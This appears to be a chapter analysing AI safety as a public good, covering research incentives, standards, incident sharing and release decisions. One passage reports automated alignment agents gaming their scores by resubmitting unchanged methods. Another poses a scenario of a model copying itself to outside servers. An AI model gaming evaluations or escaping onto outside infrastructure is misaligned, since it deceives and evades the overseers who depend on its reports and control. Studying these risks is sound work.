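Counts of safety papers depend heavily on how safety is defined. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability" among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or about one in eight, and used them to compare five leading companies with leading universities. In the peer-reviewed version, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026) call the same number of papers "AI risk and reliability" research. Under a narrower definition that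 leaves out fairness and most work on truthfulness, safety papers rose from 0.3% of papers accepted at the main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to about 8% in 2026, assuming a language model sorted them correctly by title and abstract.

These shares probably overstate how much of the laboratories' effort goes into safety. Companies rarely publish research that would help a rival improve its best models, but safety papers are often harmless to publish and good for a company's reputation. The shares can also understate the effort, since some safety work appears only in blog posts, which conference counts miss.

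The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. In the category "existential safety", Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Two of the category's four indicators are technical safety research and support for outside safety researchers. The other two cover strategy and internal monitoring, and each expert chose how to weight all four, so the grades don't measure research alone. The grades show that the panel considers the overall effort inadequate even at the leading companies.

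### When a safety method also makes a system more capable

A developer that has done the research still has to decide whether to share it. The decision is hardest when a method makes systems both safer and more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call safety-capability entanglement. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This can teach the model to decline harmful requests, but it also makes the model better at following ordinary instructions, which customers pay for.

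Suppose publishing a safety method would be worth 3 to its owner and 20 to everyone else. The owner benefits because an accident at any firm would hurt the whole industry. If publishing also lets rivals take business worth 5 from the owner, the owner is better off keeping the method secret, although publishing it would leave the group as a whole 18 better off. If the method did nothing for capability, the owner would lose no business by publishing it, and so would publish.

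Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures may require advanced capabilities. In that case, only the leading developers can do the research, and they have the most to lose by sharing it. However, publishing a method may do others more harm than good if it would help reckless developers build dangerous systems sooner.

### Where rivals could work together

Between states, the same worry becomes one of national security. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined whether cooperation in four areas of safety research might

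- push forward the most advanced AI capabilities in the world,
- help a rival more than it helps the leading country,
- expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or
- give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Why cooperation may be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used | It checks claims that a party has already made and usually adds no new abilities | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, or a partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
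| Protocols and best practices | They write down what all parties already know | States and firms may push for standards that favour themselves |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computing power and software | Every partner gets the same tools, and it is easier to see what the others do with them | General-purpose tools can also serve capability research or deliberate misuse |
| Evaluations | Some governments already test models together | Tests for weapons-related abilities can involve national secrets |

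Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, but they do not advise against the other two. They assessed risks and feasibility but did not compare benefits. That omission matters for protocols, which are low-risk partly because they codify existing knowledge and so produce little that is new. The case for verification seems stronger. Rivals will need checks that both sides trust, and each has reason to suspect a method the other developed alone. Joint development in the open, with rewards for finding flaws, would also make a backdoor harder to hide.

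Safety research is easier to share when it can be separated from capabilities, as a Cold War precedent shows. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

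Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. Since 2017, American AI safety papers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most have no foreign co-author.

More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed a similar idea in Singapore in April 2025. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research products and information that developers would gain from sharing widely, much as Boeing and Airbus work together on aviation safety. Its examples are certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. The aviation comparison fits safety thresholds and incident reports better than methods like RLHF, which also improve the product. Bucknall is less optimistic about sharing evaluations, at least those that concern weapons.

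Scientists, officials and companies met in Singapore again in May 2026. They kept the idea of mutual interest but made an exception for sensitive intellectual property. They also made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a separate research priority, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough. They added priorities on open-weight models close to the frontier and on ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems. The participants also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which would mean that a shortage of new research is only part of the problem.

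### Many hands or one success

The right number of teams for new research depends on how their results combine. Routine testing roughly follows the total-effort rule. If one team tries 1,000 attacks on a model and another tries 1,000 different ones, the developer learns from both. A new verification method is closer to a best-shot good, since one working method may be enough.

In the earlier best-shot examples, a second provider was wasteful because effort produced a known result. Research can fail, so extra attempts have some value even when only one success is needed. If n teams work independently and each has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

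P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five teams each have a 20% chance of success, the probability that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. Each additional team adds less to that chance than the one before it, from 20 percentage points for the first to 8 for the fifth.

Suppose a success is worth $100 million to everyone together and each team costs $5 million. A seventh team is just worth funding because it adds 5.2 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $5.2 million, but an eighth would add less than it costs. Together, seven teams have a 79% chance of at least one success.

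Now suppose three developers would each gain $30 million from the discovery, no matter who made it, and the remaining $10 million would go to other people. A first team is worth $6 million to any one of the developers, so one of them may pay for it. A second team is worth only $4.8 million to any of them, so none of them will pay for it. The industry runs one team when seven would be best, and the chance of success is 20% instead of 79%.

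Teams could also work one after another and stop at the first success. Up to five attempts would still give a 67% chance of success, but teams would make only 3.4 on average. Working in parallel costs more but gets a result sooner, which is worth the expense if dangerous systems may arrive before a fifth successive attempt could finish.

The 67% figure depends on the teams failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose all five rely on the same assumption, for example that a model's written reasoning reveals what it will do. If that assumption is false, all five fail. Each team's own chance of success is still 20% in every row of the table.

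| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each team's chance if it is true | Chance that at least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No shared assumption | 20% | 67% |
| 80% | 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |

When the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, even a hundred teams relying on it can't raise the chance of success above 50%. Spreading the teams across different assumptions helps more. If three of the five teams keep that assumption and the other two rely on an unrelated one that is equally likely to be true, the chance of success rises from 46% to 59% without adding any teams.

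Researchers can share an assumption because they read the same papers or use the same benchmarks. Relying on one large donor may have a similar effect if teams choose projects they expect the donor to like. A funder that counts five grants as five independent attempts may therefore be too optimistic.

### From one discovery to every developer

RLHF shows how far a single discovery can spread. Trout traces it to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Companies have since refined the method extensively, and it and methods derived from it remain central to the most advanced systems. Companies adopted it without a treaty because it made their products better. Entanglement therefore gives the owner of a method a reason to withhold it, but also gives everyone who learns of the method a reason to adopt it.

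Suppose a test with no commercial use could reveal whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability. Discovering the test is roughly a best-shot problem, because one team may be enough. Many teams then have to try it on different models to find out where it fails, and their efforts add up. If any developer's unsafe model could cause a disaster, adoption is a weakest-link problem, because everybody is protected only when every developer uses the test and acts on the result.

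Suppose five independent teams look for the test, and there is a 67% chance that at least one finds it. If it is found, each of ten developers has an independent 90% chance of adopting it, so the chance that all ten adopt it is only 35%. The overall chance of full protection is therefore about 23%.

| Change | Chance of discovery | Chance that all ten adopt | Chance of full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
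| None | 67% | 35% | 23% |
| Ten research teams instead of five | 89% | 35% | 31% |
| Each developer adopts with a 99% chance | 67% | 90% | 61% |

In this example, making the test cheap and easy to use would help much more than doubling the number of research teams. This assumes that one careless developer can endanger everybody. If a careless developer mainly endangers its own customers, each adoption helps regardless of what other developers do, and adoption by nine out of ten provides most of the protection.

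The scientists in Singapore described a real case of this kind, AI-generated images of child abuse, where they consider the science comparatively mature. The main obstacles are a lack of standards, slow adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove from a model.

A state with enough at stake may fund the discovery alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might act as a "privileged group", Olson's term for actors that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. They warn that this could still contribute to a race. Acting alone also works better for discovery than for adoption, because a government can pay for all the research and require its own companies to use the result, but it cannot adopt the method on another country's behalf.

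### When computing time does the research

So far, the cost of researchers has limited the number of teams. That may change if AI systems can do the work. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models that help develop their successors could also speed up alignment research, the part of safety research aimed at making AI systems behave as people intend.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a more concrete test, in which AI agents worked on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score,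 and posted the result where the other four could read it.

The score measured what fraction of the way training moved the model from its original result to a perfect one, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The average was geometric, so a method that produced no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. On all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

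On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, but the conditions were unequal. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods per problem, so some of their lead may come from lucky scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

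The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. The 150 training runs would also take about 75 hours of chip time, excluding scoring.

Cheaper research doesn't remove the spillover problem. In the earlier example, a firm that kept half the benefit employed 4 researchers when 16 would have been best. If the work of one researcher cost $250,000 instead of $1 million, the firm would buy the work of 64, but the best number would rise to 256. The firm would do far more safety research, but still only a quarter of what is worth doing.

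Many attempts are also less valuable if they resemble one another, and these agents shared one underlying model and one survey of the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it to favour the better of two answers. This did no obvious harm here, as scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed roughly flat. In two extra runs, the agents could submit only novel methods. In separate behavioural audits, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Similar attempts are probably acceptable when the literature already contains a good approach, but on an unsolved problem they could leave a developer with thousands of attempts that all depend on the same mistake.

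Published research still seems to be an important input for automated researchers. When the researchers removed the initial literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29.4%. When the agents could not read one another's results, the figure fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each comparison is based on single runs, so the exact numbers mean little. But if the pattern holds, a laboratory that stops publishing will slow other people's automated researchers as well as their human ones.

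If computing time becomes the main limit on safety research, developers with many chips will be able to do the most. Some research will also require access to unreleased models, which outsiders cannot buy. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Outsiders can run the published code on open-weight models, but they could not have repeated this experiment without the early version.

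The same kind of automation can also speed up work on capabilities. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may progress more slowly, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. It is easy to check whether a model has solved a programming problem, but a serious alignment failure might appear only after the model has worked independently for days. Automation could therefore increase the amount of safety work and still leave it further behind capabilities.

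All of this concerns failures that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers tasks that are hard to supervise, where research may look convincing but contain a critical error that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then be confident that a dangerous system was safe. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from these attempts, but they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

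Careful checking may then be scarcer than computing time. Suppose agents propose 1,000 methods, of which 10 work. All 10 pass a test, but so do 5% of the others. About 60 methods pass, and only one in six works. Ten times as many proposals would leave that proportion unchanged, while reducing the 5% to 1% would raise it to about half.

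## Shared standards and pooled safety information

Checking safety methods is easier if every developer runs the same tests and reports the results in the same terms. Developers usually agree on these through a standard. A standard is a document, which is non-rivalrous and usually free to read. It is also a common practice, which becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it. And it may require burdensome work that an actor would prefer to skip or falsely claim to have done. One committee can write the document for everyone, but whether anyone follows it depends on the benefits of common use and the burden of compliance.

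### One format, two games

Suppose two developers each describe their AI agents to other software in their own format, and a committee publishes a common one. If neither developer adopts it, each gets 2. If both do, customers can combine agents from both companies, and each developer gets 6. If only one adopts it, the other can use the published document to write a converter that lets its own agents send work to the adopter's. The developer that stayed out then gets 4, while the adopter, which has paid for the switch, gets only 1. In each cell, developer 1's payoff comes first.

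| | Developer 2 adopts | Developer 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 adopts** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer 1 stays out** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination problem with two equilibria. Once both developers have adopted the format, leaving it would reduce a developer's payoff from 6 to 4, so nobody has to police the standard. But a developer that adopts the format when the other hasn't sees its payoff fall from 2 to 1. Adopting is worthwhile for a developer that thinks the other is more than one-third likely to adopt too.

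Now suppose customers insist on security tests, and the format brings these benefits only if adopters test their agents, at a cost of 3.

| | Developer 2 adopts and tests | Developer 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 adopts and tests** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Developer 1 stays out** | 4, −2 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now does better by staying out, whatever the other does, so both stay out and get 2 when they could have had 3. The compliance cost has turned the coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that adopted the format but lied about the tests would do even better, at least until a customer found out.

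The standard is worth having but not self-sustaining only when testing costs between 2 and 4. If testing cost less than 2, two adopters would have no reason to leave, and if it cost more than 4, they would both be better off without the standard.

The dilemma arises only if, in addition to the cost, a developer that stays out benefits from the other's compliance. If nobody could write a converter, a developer that stayed out would get 2 whatever the other did, and two adopters who each got 3 after testing would have no reason to leave. The standard would be hard to start, because each developer would need to be at least 80% sure that the other would adopt it, but it would hold once both had adopted it.

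Agents usually keep to a shared message format because a message in the wrong format won't get through. By contrast, a developer that skips a safety test saves money immediately, while the harm may fall on someone else much later.

### When each developer prefers its own format

Developers can also agree that they need a common format and still disagree about which one. Suppose format A gives developer 1 a payoff of 6 and developer 2 a payoff of 4, format B reverses these numbers, and each gets 2 if they use different formats. Both would rather accept the other's format than stay incompatible. But if these payoffs are monthly, a developer that holds out gets 2 less each month than it would by accepting the other's format, and 2 more every month after the other gives in. A developer that expects to win quickly therefore has good reason to hold out, and if both expect this, they may stay incompatible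 for a long time.

IBM and Google avoided such a fight over how AI agents communicate. According to *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025), IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) appeared a month later. In August, IBM agreed to wind down its own protocol and contribute the technology to A2A. IBM's Kate Blair joined the committee that steers A2A, alongside representatives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others. IBM also got tools to help its existing users switch.

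A company has more reason to adopt the other side's format if it gets a seat on the committee, because the seat gives it some protection against later changes that would hurt it. Blair and Segal, who work for IBM and Google, describe the merger as a meeting of minds and don't mention any bargaining. The protocols were also only a few months old, so IBM had fewer users to move than it would have had later.

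### A2A, a standard that runs on common use

An agent that uses A2A publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents can read the card and send the agent tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers previously had to write custom code for each pair of agent systems. Ten companies could need code for 45 pairs, and an eleventh would add ten more. With a common format, each company has to support only that format.

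Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The number of supporting organisations grew from more than 50 in April 2025 to over 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The first stable version came out in March 2026. Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, and Huawei uses it to connect the assistant on its phones with the agents inside apps.

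In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2025) had set up the previous December with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its leading members. The Agentic AI Foundation says it grew from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 in that time, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation argues that direct competitors will support a protocol together only if no single participant controls it. This argument serves its own interests, since it offers neutral control, but it also fits companies' incentives, because a company that depends on a rival's format has to worry about what the rival will do with it.

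API Evangelist (2026), a blog about the interfaces through which programs exchange data, looked for agent cards on the sites listed in a large catalogue of such interfaces. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, 65 had a card, and only 10 of those cards passed every structural check. The search would have missed agents that work inside a company's private network or on a phone, so it understates use. Still, the result suggests that the number of announced supporters is a poor measure of adoption on the open web.

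The faulty cards are probably not attempts to cheat, because an unreadable card mainly hurts the agent that published it. Some may simply be out of date. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the stable version changed the message format so much that software written for the previous version could no longer read it. The official JavaScript tools took four months to catch up. Every major revision therefore creates a new coordination problem. The developers eased this one by letting their tools handle both versions.

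Developers run most of the available checks themselves. The A2A Inspector shows an agent's raw messages and lists errors, and a testing kit checks whether software in different programming languages works together. A publisher can also sign an agent's card cryptographically so that readers can detect tampering, such as a known attack that copies a trusted card and changes only the address. But a signature doesn't show whether the signer is trustworthy. A valid, signed card can still exaggerate the agent's skills, and widespread use of the cards does nothing to discourage this.

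### The EU code, a standard that costs money to follow

The clearest example of a costly safety standard is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, and signing it is voluntary, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The underlying duties are mandatory under the EU's AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

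The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists 21 signatories to the EU code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. Not all signatories bear the burden of the safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models.

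The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code's eighth commitment, developers must make particular people responsible for four tasks: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Developers must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Outsiders can check whether a company has named a risk officer, but they can't easily tell whether the company listens to that person.

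More than a year after the duties took effect, the Commission published this explanation because it considered the rules on who is responsible for what especially unclear. Like the known threshold in the Vienna experiment, a checklist of what counts as compliance may help willing developers, but it does nothing to make unwilling ones comply.

Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. In the example above, an extra benefit worth 2 to developers who adopt the standard and test would raise their payoff from 3 to 5. That is more than the 4 they would get from staying out, so the standard would be self-sustaining again. But this works only if the benefit depends on doing the tests. If signing is enough to earn lighter scrutiny, a developer can sign, skip the tests and be less likely to get caught.

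The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its AI Office can now request documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. The channel could be especially useful for a safety standard, because employees can see skipped safety work that is hidden from customers.

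The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The requests don't prove that any of these companies broke the law, but many had not published a summary, which is a duty anyone can check. Without enforcement, companies are unlikely to do better on duties that outsiders cannot see.

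Some standards combine both problems. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and over 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Companies have a reason to agree on a common format, because detection software must be able to recognise the marks. But even with a common format, a company whose customers want to pass off generated images as photographs has a reason to leave the marks out.

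### Pooling information among members

Developers also need to know where safeguards have failed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, runs a private channel for this, open only to its members. It has six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

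- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a developer's systems
- worrying capabilities, such as skills that could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The pool is a club good, since the Forum can keep outsiders from reading the reports.

Excluding outsiders can make developers more willing to share. Suppose each of the six members finds one flaw a year that also affects the others' models, and learning of another member's flaw is worth 2. A member loses 3 by disclosing a flaw to the other members, because disclosure takes staff time and helps competitors. It loses 12 by disclosing the flaw publicly, because attackers can read it too. If all six share privately, each gains 10 from the others' reports and loses 3, which leaves it 7 better off than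 if none had shared. If all six publish, each gains 10 but loses 12, which leaves it 2 worse off than if none had shared.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives similar reasons for restricting pooled information to members. Companies withhold information if they expect sharing it to lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The agreement therefore lets members use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, evaluations and threat detection. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* adds that a company's lawyers and press officers may approve sharing research on extreme risks with other laboratories even if they would object to publishing it.

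Exclusion doesn't stop free riding inside the club, though. In the example, a member that reads the others' reports and hides its own flaw gains 10 instead of 7. The other members could threaten to expel it, but only if they knew it was hiding something. The same commenter notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

There is some evidence that members share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 mentions exchanges of security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and says that these have helped members make their systems safer. It gives no counts, and outsiders cannot check the claim. But the Forum has used the shared information to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes, which suggests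 that the sharing is more than a formality.

The agreement leaves out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer, along with independent researchers and the public. A smaller company's model may keep a flaw for months after the six members have fixed it in theirs. This hurts the members too if that model can cause a disaster that affects everyone. Researchers can't check the findings, and customers can't tell how often safeguards fail. Outsiders also have to trust that the members discuss only safety. Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, and the Forum says its procedures comply. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's director asked the US Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law.

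The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. More members would mean more reports and fewer unprotected models, but secrets are harder to keep in a larger group. If each member has an independent 2% chance of leaking a sensitive report, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six members and 45% with thirty. The reports are non-rivalrous, but their secrecy isn't, because each new reader makes a leak a little more likely. A pool could reduce this risk by sending the fix to many developers and the details of the attack to only a few.

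### Reporting incidents

The Forum distinguishes its pool from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after something has gone wrong. The authority may keep the report confidential, and only a public record is a public good.

| | Members' pool | Report to an authority | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Members | Officials | Anyone |
| When companies contribute | Continuously, often before any harm | After an event that meets set criteria | Usually after an event |
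| Why they contribute | They learn from others | The law usually requires it | Reputation, a legal duty or pressure after others expose the event |
| Main weakness | Outsiders can't check it | It may miss near misses | It can embarrass companies or help attackers |

A company that reports its own failure bears the embarrassment, while others get most of the benefit of learning from it. Companies are therefore likely to disclose too little voluntarily, especially about failures that outsiders would not notice. A legal duty to report can help, but officials still have to detect violations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

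The Forum wants narrow definitions of what companies must report, so that trivial reports don't bury serious ones. It also warns that companies will share less in the pool if doing so can trigger a duty to report. Both points are reasonable, but they come from a body whose members would have to do the reporting. A narrow definition would also leave near misses to voluntary channels, where outsiders would never learn of them. With few disasters so far, near misses may be most of the available evidence. An authority could publish summaries of them without naming the company or including technical details that would help an attacker.

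### Knowing what others will do in a crisis

Even with a full record of past failures, a developer wouldn't know how others will respond to the next one. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. These policies set internal triggers, such as a test result that obliges a developer to add safeguards before release, but they barely address problems that cross company boundaries. For example, if a model copied itself to outside servers but failed to improve itself further, it would be unclear how serious the danger was or who should act.

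Mengesha attributes this gap to incentives. A developer that prepares for a crisis may have to slow its work, limit a release or pay for standby staff, while the benefits spread across society. It also gives up some freedom if it announces its plans in advance, since vagueness can help it in dealings with regulators and competitors. Mengesha concludes that preparedness, which the paper calls "robustness", has the structure of a public good, and that developers will supply too little of it.

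This is right about the incentives, but preparedness includes several kinds of goods. A calmer, better-run response is a public good because it benefits everyone. A response plan is non-rivalrous, but its owner can keep it secret. Emergency engineers are rivalrous, so if ten companies all plan to call the same specialist firm, each plan may look adequate, but the plans can't all work at once.

Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry could reveal such conflicts. An independent panel would choose possible crises. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans in a standard form, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

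Suppose a model has copied itself to rented servers. The cloud company will shut the servers down when a government agency tells it to. The agency will act once it has a technical report from the developer. The developer can't write the report without the cloud company's records, which the company releases only after the agency asks for them. Each plan is sensible on its own, but together they leave all three waiting. If they had filed their plans in advance, a reviewer could have noticed that each was waiting for another, and the cloud company could have agreed to release the records without waiting for the agency to ask.

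Other fields already have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. Mengesha admits that AI is harder to categorize and that the institutions that deal with it may not have decades to learn from experience.

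The experimental evidence for the registry is weaker than Mengesha suggests. Mengesha blames players' doubts about one another's responses for the collapse of cooperation that Barrett and Dannenberg found when the threshold was uncertain. A registry could reduce those doubts, but players still wouldn't know where the threshold is. In Vienna, pledges helped the weakest-link groups much less when the groups did not know the threshold. The registry would probably work best with triggers that everyone can recognise, such as a copy of a model running on an outside server, and less well with triggers such as "a dangerous level of autonomy".

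Companies might also file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and requiring deposits that companies would lose if they failed to act. But Mengesha thinks that transparency may improve coordination considerably even without legal commitments, and that starting a small registry among willing participants is better than waiting for a global agreement.

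That seems right for the parts of a plan that nobody gains by breaking, such as whom to call first, which records to send and what to call each level of danger. The three organisations in the example all wanted the servers shut down and only needed to agree on the order of steps. It is less convincing for a promise to take a profitable model offline. Other companies would benefit if the developer kept that promise, but the developer might lose less by breaking it and forfeiting a small deposit.

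## Harm that one actor can cause: security, model release and pauses

If nine companies take a dangerous kind of model offline and a tenth leaves its own running, people can still misuse the tenth company's model. Preventing this kind of harm is a weakest-link good, because one careless actor is enough to cause it. For anyone who wants the harm to happen, causing it is a best-shot problem, because only one attempt has to succeed. For example, a spy needs only one successful theft to get a secret, so everyone who holds the secret has to protect it.

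### A secret with several holders

Suppose five laboratories each hold the weights of an equally dangerous model. In any year, four of them have a 1% chance of losing the weights to a thief, and the fifth has a 20% chance. If the thefts are unrelated, the chance that all five keep their weights is

0.99⁴ × 0.80 ≈ 0.77

However careful the other four become, this figure can't rise above 0.80.

| Change | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
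|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| The four careful laboratories halve their risk | 22% |
| The fifth laboratory halves its risk | 14% |

Unrelated accidents follow the weakest-link rule only loosely and are closer to the total-effort rule than they look. Cutting one percentage point from the fifth laboratory's risk lowers the total risk by 0.96 points, and cutting a point from any other laboratory's risk still lowers it by 0.78. The fifth laboratory matters most because it has by far the most risk to remove. But when a thief can choose a target, as when a foreign spy agency studies all five laboratories and attacks only the easiest one, better security at the other four achieves nothing.

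Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, reflects this problem. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, that security strong enough to stop state-level attackers now appears only among the industry-wide recommendations. That makes sense if rivals hold comparable weights and protect them poorly. But if one company is well ahead, only its weights are worth stealing, so the outcome depends on its own security.

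### A release that nobody can undo

A thief may keep stolen weights private, but a developer that publishes its weights can't recall them.

Suppose four developers plan to publish similar weights after 6, 9, 12 and 18 months. Everyone else then has six months to prepare. If the slowest developer waits until month 24, nobody gains any time. If the fastest waits until month 9, everyone gains three months, but waiting until month 12 adds nothing more, because the second developer publishes at month 9 anyway. (Open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the first developer's restraint may not buy much time even when it works.)

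Waiting for more information is often worthwhile because a release is permanent. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case publishing it is worth 10 to the world, and a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case publishing it is worth −150. Publishing now has an expected value of −6. If a year of testing would show which case is true, and the delay reduces the benefit from 10 to 8, waiting has an expected value of 7.2.

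A rival could publish a similar model during that year. If there is an even chance of this, and the rival's release would have the same effects, the expected value of waiting falls to 0.6, which is still better than the −6 from publishing now. For a developer that cares only about the common good, the argument that "someone else will publish it anyway" reduces the value of caution but isn't a reason to publish first. It becomes a reason only if the developer gains from being first, for example by winning customers or fame.

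### When everyone means well

A developer can also cause harm in good faith. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a certain action alone, and each estimates the action's value with some error. If the action is harmful and each of n actors has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance of at least one success among n research teams.

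Suppose ten well-meaning developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a release safe. The chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 developers it is 64%, and with 50 it is 92%.

Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The average of the ten developers' estimates may be accurate, but whether the release happens depends on the most optimistic one.

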